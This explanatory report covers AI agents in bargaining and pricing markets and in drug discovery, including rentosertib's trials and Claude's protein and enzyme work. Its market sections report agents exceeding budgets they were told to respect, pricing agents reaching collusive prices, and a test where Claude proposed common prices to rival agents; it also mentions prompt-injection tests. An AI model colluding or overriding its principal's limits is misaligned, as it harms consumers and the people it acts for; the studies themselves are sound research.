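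The volunteers worked for an AI company, chose to take part and traded cheap goods with colleagues, so they had little reason to exploit each other. Anthropic was also studying its own models, and compared only two of them. It acknowledges that, because the agents chose which trades to make, the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. People did not bargain for themselves in any of the four markets, so the experiment shows that Opus users did better than Haiku users, but not that either group did better than it would have without an agent.

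### Agents that overpay, break budgets or stall

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger purchases. Agents running on nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargained over cars, electronics and property. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its budget, which the researchers set at five levels, from 20% below wholesale to 20% above retail. The researchers told both agents to refuse any deal that broke their limits.

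Some models accepted such deals anyway. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 6.3% and 5.8%. OpenAI's more recent o3 exceeded the budget in 2.7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5%. All the overruns happened when the budget was below the retail price, and buyers with such budgets are the least likely to have money to spare.

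With generous budgets, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the listed retail price, often after the seller had asked for the buyer's budget and aimed its next offer at that figure. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend, and average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below retail can only stay within it by getting a discount. Even so, this is another reason to keep the spending limit out of the agent's prompt.

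Other negotiations stalled. Some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. Weaker models with low budgets did this most.

Zhu and colleagues also matched DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, against weaker models. Compared with talks in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14% less, and buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2% more. The average price in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so the result mostly reflects property sales. Paying 2% more for a $400,000 house adds $8,000.

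### The influence of the first offer

An agent that respects its limits may still give too much weight to the first number it sees, a bias called anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this bias. Each model bargained with a copy of itself in 100 games over an item worth between 20 and 40 to the seller and between 60 and 80 to the buyer. The researchers recorded where the opening offer and the final price fell between the two valuations. The rank correlation between these two positions, which is 1 if a higher opening offer always goes with a higher final price, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Opening offers also clustered on round numbers such as 50, whatever the item was worth to the seller.

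Ríos and colleagues conclude that better reasoning has not removed anchoring, but the correlation between opening offers and final prices is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, perfectly rational parties settle at the opening offer, so the two prices can match without anchoring. The researchers also expressed both prices relative to the same two valuations, which creates some correlation by itself. An experiment that set opening offers at random would be a better test. The round numbers are harder to dismiss, and an opponent who can predict an agent's opening offer can prepare for it.

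The study also included a tournament between six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to get more than its opponents as both buyer and seller, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles, even though its scores on general benchmarks are very close to those of the full GPT-4.1. A firm therefore can't judge how well an agent will bargain from its model's rank on general benchmarks.

In a market, an agent also has to choose whom to deal with. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulated market. Its experiments test whether agents favour businesses because of their search ranking or the order in which proposals arrive, and whether fake credentials, psychological persuasion or prompt injection can sway them. A bias towards early proposals could do more damage than a slightly bad price, because sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from offering better goods, and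 buyers whose agents shared a model would all reward the same sellers.

### What newer models have changed

Several of these failures have become rarer. DeepSeek's models, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini never paid above the retail price in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, and the flagship models that Liang and Xu tested in 2026 almost never accepted a losing contract. The 12% rate of budget overruns came from a small, old model. It may still be relevant to a shopper whose agent runs on a phone, but not to a firm that can pay for a leading model. It is unclear whether the models of 2026 depend less on opening offers than earlier models did.

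The gap between strong and weak agents is less likely to disappear. It showed up in all three studies above, although Liang and Xu found that the ranking becomes less consistent when the models come from different providers. Better models reduce mistakes on both sides, but the price depends on how the two agents compare. As long as developers sell a cheap model alongside a better one, some people will bargain at a disadvantage.

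### How pricing agents reach high prices without agreeing to

Most consumers don't bargain. Shops post prices, and competition keeps those prices down if each shop gains by undercutting the others. Whether a shop gains depends on what happens after it cuts its price.

Suppose two shops sell similar headphones. At competitive prices, each earns $800 a week. If both charge more, each earns $1,200. A shop that cuts its price while its rival stays high earns $1,800, but only for the week it takes the rival to respond. If the rival then returns to the competitive price for good, both shops earn $800 a week from then on. With a weekly discount factor *d*, keeping the price high is worth 1,200 / (1 − *d*) in total, and cutting it is worth 1,800 + 800*d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping it high is at least as profitable when

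*d* ≥ (1,800 − 1,200) / (1,800 − 800) = 0.6

A week's delay reduces the value of a real shop's profits by far less than 40%, so both shops may keep prices high without communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it only requires each shop to see the other's price and expect that a price cut would start a price war.

The theory shows only that such an outcome is possible. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether language models reach it without being told to. Two GPT-4 agents, each working for a different firm, set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The prompt told them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

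With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price in this market was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts the researchers compared. One prompt reminded agents that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. The other repeated the goal of making a profit, which led to even higher prices and near-monopoly profits. A merchant could write either prompt without intending to collude.

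In their notes, the agents sometimes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with one such warning and let it choose again. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting the competitor lowered them by about as much. The replacement also erased whatever else the agent had written, and fewer than 0.3% of the original sentences mentioned price wars, so fear of a price war is probably only part of the explanation. Consistent with the theory, the agents also tended to lower their prices after the rival did, and those with the high-price prompt reacted more strongly and for longer.

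The problem persists with better models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the high-price prompt, prices averaged 1.79.

### When high prices break down

In that experiment the two firms were nearly identical, which makes coordination easier. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using agents built on DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by prompting it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

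| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one older trial-and-error algorithm | 2 to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
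| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers brought prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed it. Adding a third seller did not help customers either, although the agents took longer to settle on a price.

The effect of patience conflicts with a result from Fish and colleagues, who told agents that earlier profit was better than later profit and found that prices barely changed. The two experiments used different models and wording. Until someone explains why the results differ, regulators should not rely on such an instruction to keep prices down.

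Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that the information an agent receives can matter more than how it sets its price. They tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheaper seller takes every sale and most standard pricing algorithms end up pricing close to cost. Agents that read the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each period still kept prices high. Agents that received a summary of their own results, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 periods, drove prices down almost to the minimum. When the researchers changed one feature at a time in a less competitive market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices most, though results varied widely between runs. An auditor who checked only the model and the prompt could miss both features.

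Firms may adopt pricing agents whether or not prices rise. Against four standard algorithms, the agents with summarised histories earned 71 to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting algorithms that adapted slowly. This advantage may not last once rivals improve. One algorithm, which used its rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned, made 71% of the combined profit against an agent with the full price history.

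All of this evidence comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for there to be large-scale public data. They cite a study of older pricing algorithms in the German petrol market, which found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the algorithms.

### Why competition law struggles with this

In the United States and the European Union, the main ban on price-fixing covers agreements and similar coordination between firms. A firm does not normally break the law by watching its rivals' prices and responding to them. This distinction works for human cartels because their members usually have to meet or exchange messages, which leaves evidence for investigators to find. Two merchants who used the agents from the experiment by Fish and colleagues would leave no such evidence, and each could truthfully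 say they had asked only for profit. A merchant who checked first might be falsely reassured, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT, it replied that it would not help sellers collude.

Agents that can exchange messages may go further. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". That resembles an ordinary cartel, and the messages would be evidence. But if none of the firms' managers knew about the messages, a court would still have to decide what the firms had agreed to.

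Prosecutors have signalled that ignorance will not be a good defence. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". His warning gives firms a reason to understand their pricing software, but it doesn't make parallel pricing an agreement.

Regulators could instead target the conditions that make high prices stable. Keppo and colleagues think their results on unequal data support the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, because the case targeted information-sharing between competitors. They also suggest that regulators reviewing a merger consider whether it would make firms' pricing objectives more alike. Regulators may also need to watch vendors. Hadfield and Koh point out that a company selling agents to competing firms could profit from agents that are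 good at keeping prices high.

### What agents add to a market, and who gains

Many worthwhile trades never happen because finding a partner and settling terms takes too long. Hadfield and Koh expect agents to reduce this time substantially by researching products and checking prices for people. Walmart's contracts with small suppliers are an example from business. In Project Deal, people needed only a short interview to sell things they no longer wanted, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

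People who bargain badly could gain most. If aggressive instructions bring no better prices, as Anthropic found, someone who hates haggling can do about as well as a confident negotiator who uses the same model. Even a weak agent may be better than none. The owner of the folding bicycle got $38 with Haiku, $27 less than with Opus, but that is still a gain if the bicycle would otherwise have gone unsold.

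Some trades will be mistakes. One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. According to Hadfield and Koh, errors like this don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the errors are independent and cancel out on average. If many agents favour the same marketplace, or a third party manipulates them, prices no longer reflect what people want.

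Principals could also waste the gains by making their agents too tough. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" in which each side tries to win a larger share by giving its agent preferences that differ from its own. In the packing-box example, if the retailer lowers its agent's ceiling from $100 to $88 and the supplier raises its agent's floor from $80 to $92, the talks fail even though both agents follow their mandates, and the firms lose the whole $20 surplus.

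How much the weaker side gains depends first on its alternatives. A shopper whose agent can compare 20 competing shops can refuse a bad offer, while a small supplier with one large customer can't, however good its agent is. It also depends on the quality of the agent. Zhu and colleagues worry about consumers who use a small model on their own device to bargain with a merchant's large one. People also need a way to tell when they are doing badly, since the participants in Project Deal could not. Records of what others paid for similar goods and independent tests of agents' bargaining would help.

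A shopper's agent needs to see every shop's price to find the cheapest, but publishing those prices also lets the shops' agents watch each other. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that this helps to keep prices high. A marketplace could show shoppers current prices and withhold the price history from sellers, but this would be difficult to enforce because a seller's agent can visit the site as a shopper and keep its own record.

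## How AI agents design drugs, and where people still decide

A purchasing agent can commit its principal with a single message, but a molecule designed by an AI agent must pass years of tests, many of them in laboratories and hospitals, before a doctor may prescribe it. Drug development has many approval gates, points that work cannot pass until a person, a test or an institution has accepted it. AI has changed the work before the first few gates far more than the work after them.

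### From target to approval

Most drugs attach to a protein in the body, called the target, and change what it does. Researchers choose a target that they believe drives a disease and look for molecules that attach to it. They make some of these molecules and test them on isolated proteins and on cells. Then, in a step called optimisation, they adjust the best ones, aiming for a molecule that dissolves, lasts long enough in the body and doesn't affect other proteins.

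Animal studies then test whether the molecule is safe enough to give to people. Phase I trials test safety and dosing, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for the first signs of benefit in patients, and phase III trials test for benefit in more patients over a longer period. The table shows a typical division of the work.

| Step | What AI can do | Who decides | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
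| Choice of target | Rank proteins using patient data and published research | Research team | The company agrees to fund the project |
| Generation of molecules | Propose structures that should fit the target | Chemists, who pick which ones to make | Someone can actually make the molecule |
| Laboratory tests | Suggest tests and analyse results | Research team | The molecule has the intended effect on proteins and cells |
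| Optimisation | Predict which changes will help | Chemists | The company picks one candidate to develop |
| Animal studies | Predict some toxic effects | Company and toxicologists | A regulator and an ethics committee allow a human trial |
| Phase I | Help to plan the trial | Company and trial doctors | Volunteers tolerate the drug |
| Phase II | Help to select patients and forecast results | Company and trial doctors | Signs of benefit justify a larger trial |
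| Phase III | Help to select patients and forecast results | Company and trial doctors | The drug meets a goal that the company fixed in advance |
| Approval | Help to write the application | Regulator | The regulator judges that benefits outweigh risks |

A company controls the first four gates and could hand them to an agent, but it can't hand over the later ones because they depend on outside institutions and on how patients respond. Regulators have begun to issue guidance on evidence that AI helps to produce. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, told Tech Brew (2025) that even very successful design tools would leave about 90 further steps before a drug reached the market.

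### A target and a molecule for rentosertib

The best-documented case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF). This disease gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found its drug target. The team used a program called PandaOmics to score and rank possible targets, based on tissue data from IPF patients, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, clinical trials and grant applications. They restricted the list to kinases, a family of enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for novelty and for targets that a small molecule could reach. A kinase called TNIK ranked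 first, but people had chosen the filters, and different ones could have put another target at the top.

To check the ranking method, the team trained its models on data from before a certain date and tested whether they predicted which targets drug companies pursued afterwards. This shows that the models can anticipate the industry's interests, but drugs against the predicted targets may still not work, since the industry often pursues targets that fail.

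The choice of TNIK also built more on earlier research than some accounts suggest. Ren and colleagues say that earlier studies had connected TNIK to several processes that drive fibrosis, but that nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF. Other scientists had already made molecules that block TNIK and published structures showing how they attach. In a press release from Insilico Medicine (2026), however, Zuojun Xu, the doctor leading the phase III trial, says that TNIK had never been linked to fibrosis.

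With the help of those structures, the team picked the pocket on TNIK where the new molecule should sit. They told a second program, Chemistry42, which chemical bond the molecule should form there and which neighbouring cavity it should fill. The program generated molecular structures to match. The team then chose which ones to make and test, based on how easy they were to make, how new they were and how drug-like they looked.

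The first molecules attached to TNIK strongly but would have made poor drugs. Liver preparations broke them down quickly, they dissolved poorly, and they interfered with enzymes the body uses to clear other medicines. Further rounds of optimisation led to rentosertib. Going from the start of the target search to choosing a candidate for development took about 18 months. Ren and colleagues had no comparison team working without AI, so the time saved is hard to measure.

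Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team tested, but at higher doses it also blocks several others, most of which have known roles in fibrosis. So even if the drug helps patients, that would not fully prove that PandaOmics picked the right target, because some of the benefit could come from blocking the other kinases.

PandaOmics returned a ranking and Chemistry42 returned structures, but people decided what to do with both, so neither program was an agent. On the scale Feng and colleagues proposed, the scientists were operators or at most collaborators. The trials of rentosertib therefore test what generative software can do when chemists use it, and provide little evidence about whether a company could delegate the same decisions to an agent.

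### What the trials of rentosertib have found

After studies in mice and rats, a phase I trial in 78 healthy people found the drug safe and tolerable. The first evidence about whether it helps patients came from a phase IIa trial, which is a small, early phase II trial. *Nature Medicine* published the results in 2025, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the main figures. The 71 patients were randomly assigned to 12 weeks of either a placebo (17 people) or one of three doses of rentosertib (18 people each), and neither they nor their doctors knew which they were getting.

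The change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, attracted the most attention. Patients on the top dose, 60 mg once a day, gained an average of 98.4 mL, while patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL. The 95% confidence intervals, which show how precise these averages are, run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. The placebo interval is wide enough to include both losses and gains, so the trial data don't establish whether patients on placebo got worse.

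The two groups differed by 118.7 mL. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% interval for that difference of about −10 to 250 mL, so the results are compatible with a large benefit and, just barely, with none.

The result also calls for caution because the comparison uses the best of three doses, and picking the best of several results tends to exaggerate the effect. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) confirms that the trial mainly tested safety, and that lung function was among its secondary and exploratory measures. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that develops over years. Patients' quality-of-life ratings were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved in the top-dose group. In the drug's favour, the company reports that higher doses went with better lung function, which is less likely to happen by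 chance than a good result in a single group.

Overall, side effects were about as common on the drug as on placebo, and the company says the trial met its safety goal. But seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. In groups this small, both that difference and the gain in lung function could be due to chance, so readers shouldn't accept one and dismiss the other.

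The phase III trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient. The trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is the yearly loss of lung capacity, and it will also record how long patients go before their disease gets worse. Xu expects approval three to four years after phase III starts if all goes well. The AI-assisted design took 18 months, so even making it instantaneous would save at most half the time the trial and review are expected to take.

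### Robin and the search for an eye drug

Newer systems make some of the choices that Insilico's scientists made themselves. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents from the research organisation FutureHouse. Two of its agents search the literature and a third analyses experimental data. The researchers gave Robin only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys central vision.

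Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to test how well cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process that weakens in patients. Robin then reviewed about 400 papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might strengthen this process, and ranked them the same way.

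The researchers tested the top five in the laboratory. They replaced the material Robin had proposed for the cells to absorb with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They then uploaded the data with instructions on which type of analysis to run. One of the five, a chemical called Y-27632, looked promising. Robin suggested a follow-up experiment on gene activity and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, another eye disease.

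Ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of the beads 7.5-fold in the agent's analysis, but 1.75-fold in a human analysis of the same data. Both results favour the drug, but they would lead to quite different expectations of it. Ghareeb and colleagues note that this kind of analysis depends on judgements about which cells to count, and that the agent's results vary from run to run even with identical data. Robin can run ten analyses and combine them, which should reduce random variation but wouldn't correct a mistake that all ten share. The agent also depended heavily on prompts written by specialists.

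Robin chose the disease mechanism, the test and the drugs to consider. People chose the disease, decided how many candidates to test, changed the protocol and did all the physical work. The work confirmed only an effect on cells in a dish, and nobody gave ripasudil to a patient with the disease, although the paper's abstract describes Robin as having "identified and validated" a treatment candidate. The idea also had a precedent in a paper Robin found, which showed that Y-27632 improved the same process in cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect that paper to a treatment, which is still useful if human researchers had overlooked the connection.

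### The Virtual Lab and Google's Co-Scientist

Other systems divide the reasoning among agents with different roles. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a system in which a "principal investigator" agent sets the agenda for specialist agents in immunology, machine learning and biology, and a critic agent looks for errors. The agents' task was to design nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can attach to a virus.

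The agents started from four known nanobodies and assembled a series of existing programs to improve them. One program suggested mutations, another predicted how the altered nanobody would sit against the virus, and a third refined the result. The agents then used a weighted score to pick 92 designs. In laboratory tests, most of the improvement was narrow. One altered nanobody became able to attach to two newer variants of the virus, JN.1 and KP.3, and another became able to attach to JN.1. The agents chose the method and the designs, but they couldn't perform the physical experiments needed to confirm the results. Attaching to a virus is only an early requirement for a drug, since a nanobody may attach without stopping an infection.

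Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, has them compete in a tournament, and uses the results to improve the next set. A scientist supplies the research goal and earlier evidence. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reports that the system helped find existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia. Experiments on cells supported these suggestions. The word "helped" doesn't specify how much of the selection the system did itself. Many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish also fail in patients.

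### Claude as a protein designer

Anthropic gave agents more freedom in an experiment described in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two Claude models designed minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. People picked the targets and wrote a prompt of roughly 30,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They then approved requests for things such as network access and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice. Claude decided where on each target the protein should attach, ran specialist design programs, revised the results and chose 30 designs per target.

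Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets with usable data had at least one successful design. Success rates ranged from 22.6% to 35.1% depending on the model and set-up, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein with a smooth surface, clearly worked. Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, failed on a target linked to inflammation where Opus 4.8 succeeded, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

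Outside testing makes the count of working designs fairly credible, but the comparison with other projects is weaker. Most of the targets are common benchmarks, so Claude could draw on published research about them, and the typical rate comes from a public database covering different projects. Claude also had up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips for a 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running non-stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. According to R&D World, it paid about $400 million in stock for a drug-design start-up and plans its own drug discovery programme.

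During the design stage, people were close to observers on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but they still made the consequential choice to order the proteins. Anthropic acknowledges that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that strong attachment is only the first step towards one.

The same report describes a smaller test of how well an agent reads laboratory measurements. Claude Opus 5 estimated the purity of a chemical sample at 96.4%, and a contract laboratory had found 96.33%. In a separate measurement, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected this to two. The test used one routine sample with a known answer. Robin's data on eye cells needed more judgement, which may explain why the agent and the human analyst differed so much there.

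### Laboratories that run themselves

In all these projects, people or outside companies did the laboratory work. A self-driving laboratory would automate it. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. The main attraction is speed, since proposing 30 drugs in an afternoon saves little time if each round of tests takes a month.

Insilico Medicine says that an AI-driven automated laboratory helped show that blocking TNIK reduces several markers of ageing in cells. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that Anthropic has opened a laboratory near San Francisco and is studying whether AI can control its robots with little human involvement. Neither example shows a laboratory finding drugs on its own, because Insilico's result is in cells and Anthropic is still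 testing whether its approach is feasible.

Robots are good at repeating a standard procedure thousands of times, but they have more trouble with one-off tasks, such as noticing that a cell culture looks unhealthy or improvising when a part doesn't fit. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that robots are not close to doing the fiddly tasks of this kind that a good student does almost by instinct. If he is right, self-driving laboratories will first take over routine screening, where a company can specify in advance what counts as a good result.

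### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

It can be hard to tell what an agent chose by itself, even when its developer publishes an account of the work. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company suspected the system might lead to a new way of editing genes. It claimed in its report that the AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

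Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to find interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them five known examples. Scripps News reports that 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and reported it. The scientists analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory, but nobody yet knows what the system does. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic acknowledges that earlier research had already identified the enzyme. The company's claim to a discovery rests on the DNA pattern beside the enzyme's gene.

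Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he had been studying the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. He had not published this work, but he had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a paper about it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, says that reporters reviewed Rodríguez Mestre's messages and figures. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told them many people in the field knew about these systems.

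Mestre's claim to have been first is therefore well supported, but there is no evidence that his files helped Anthropic's agents. The company says it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot access them. Mestre concedes that he cannot show otherwise, and thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than Anthropic's description suggests.

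That explanation is plausible. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the six people behind the report are senior molecular biologists. Such experts can strongly steer a search through the examples they provide and the database they pick, without naming the answer. But an agent that picks one odd pattern out of thousands of candidates has done more than follow instructions. Anthropic did not disclose its exact prompts. Publishing them with the agents' logs would show how much direction people gave, but not what was in the model's training data.

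The dispute may change how scientists use agents even if nobody resolves it. Mestre is moving his projects to other companies' models, and Finkelstein expects many researchers to hesitate to share unpublished results with such tools. A drug company has even more reason to hesitate, because it could lose a patent if a structure leaked.

### How AI-discovered drugs have fared in trials

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Yet investors have put more than $18 billion into over 200 AI drug companies, and 75 drugs or vaccines have entered clinical trials, according to a Boston Consulting Group count cited by Fortune (2025).

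Some early promises now look very optimistic. *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*, in Endpoints News, reports that Recursion, one of the best-known companies, set out to discover 100 clinical-stage drugs in its first ten years but had four about ten years on. In May 2025 it dropped three candidates to cut costs. Bilodeau's (2026) PharmaVoice article, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, adds that Recursion's main candidate, for a disease of blood vessels in the brain, had produced disappointing results. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond phase I.

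Recursion's REC-4881 has had better results. It is for people with an inherited condition that causes hundreds or thousands of growths in the bowel, which can turn into cancer. In a trial due to finish in 2027, the drug reduced the growths by a median of 43% over three months, and most patients still had reductions 12 weeks after they stopped taking it. Recursion licensed the molecule from the drug company Takeda after its own software suggested the new use, so AI did not design it.

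*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials? (2024)* found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules across the industry succeeded in phase I, well above the historical average. The advantage seems to disappear in phase II, where AI-discovered drugs have failed about as often as others, according to an AJMC report that draws on the *Nature Medicine* paper about rentosertib.

The contrast makes sense given what each phase tests. A molecule can pass phase I if people tolerate it and it behaves as expected in the body, and chemists can optimise both properties before the trial. In phase II, the drug has to improve patients' condition. Even a well-made molecule fails if its target doesn't matter much to the illness, and researchers can only find out whether it does by testing the drug in patients.

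Suppose that 60% of ordinary drug candidates pass phase I, 30% of those pass phase II, and 60% of those that remain pass phase III and win approval. Out of 100 candidates, about 11 reach the market. If AI raised the phase I rate to 85% and changed nothing else, the number would rise to about 15. If it instead doubled the phase II rate to 60%, about 22 would reach the market. Under these assumptions, choosing better targets would add far more approved drugs than designing better molecules.

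The phase I advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Few AI-discovered drugs have results so far, and companies differ in what they call AI-discovered. Some tallies include new uses for old drugs, which have often already passed a safety trial. Rentosertib will be a more direct test because both its target and its molecule came from AI, but one success or failure would be little evidence about other AI-discovered drugs.

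## How a drug-design agent's choices can cause harm

A badly chosen molecule causes harm only when people act on the choice. A company can spend years on a drug that can't work, patients can take a drug with a danger that nobody measured, or the person running the search can deliberately look for a dangerous molecule. The first two harms often begin with how the agent chooses molecules. No laboratory can make and test a million of them, so the agent ranks them by a predicted score and selects the best few.

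### Why the top-scoring molecule disappoints

A molecule's predicted score is its true value plus an error. The errors may average zero across all candidates, but they average above zero among the top-ranked molecules, because a large positive error helps a molecule reach the top. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this affects decisions generally, so someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased.

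How much less depends on how widely the true values and the errors vary. If the two are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected true value of a molecule with a given score is

score × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a more general version, for AI models that developers optimise against an imperfect measure of quality.

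Suppose both variances are 1, so that on average half of any score is error. The best of 1,000 candidates then has a score of about 4.6 but a true value of about 2.3. The best of a million has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. The larger search finds a better molecule, but the true value rises by only half as much as the score, and the gap between them grows from 2.3 to 3.4. A better predictor can be a good substitute for a larger search. Halving the typical error would raise the true value of the best of 1,000 to about 2.9, which is roughly half the gain from searching a thousand times as many molecules.

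Laboratory tests of docking fit this picture fairly well. Docking software places a molecule in a pocket of a protein and scores the fit. In *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025), researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules against a bacterial enzyme and tested 1,521 of them. The hit rate, meaning the share of tested molecules that worked, was twice that of a search through 99 million, and the hits were more potent. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) found a hit rate of about 17% both when they searched 7 million molecules (6 of 34 tested) and when they searched 2.6 billion (49 of 290), but the best molecule from the larger search bound over 14 times more strongly. This comparison is loose, because the two searches used different forms of the receptor and 34 molecules is a small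 sample.

Searching more widely was therefore worthwhile in both projects, but in the second, five out of six chosen molecules still failed, even after chemists had filtered the list and inspected it by eye. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that docking still produces many false positives, and that recent models for predicting how proteins and molecules fit together don't reliably identify them.

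### When a harder search finds worse molecules

The formula assumes that very large errors are as rare as a bell curve implies, but a real predictor may be very wrong about a few unusual molecules. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 has a quirk that always gives it a near-perfect score, although it doesn't work. A search through 1,000 molecules has about a 1% chance of including one of these. A search through a million will include about ten, and they will take the top ten places. A company that can afford to test only ten molecules would then test only ones that don't work.

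El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from optimising an imperfect measure depends on how common extreme measurement errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which optimisation stays useful while extreme true values are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, higher scores stop leading to better results and eventually lead to worse ones.

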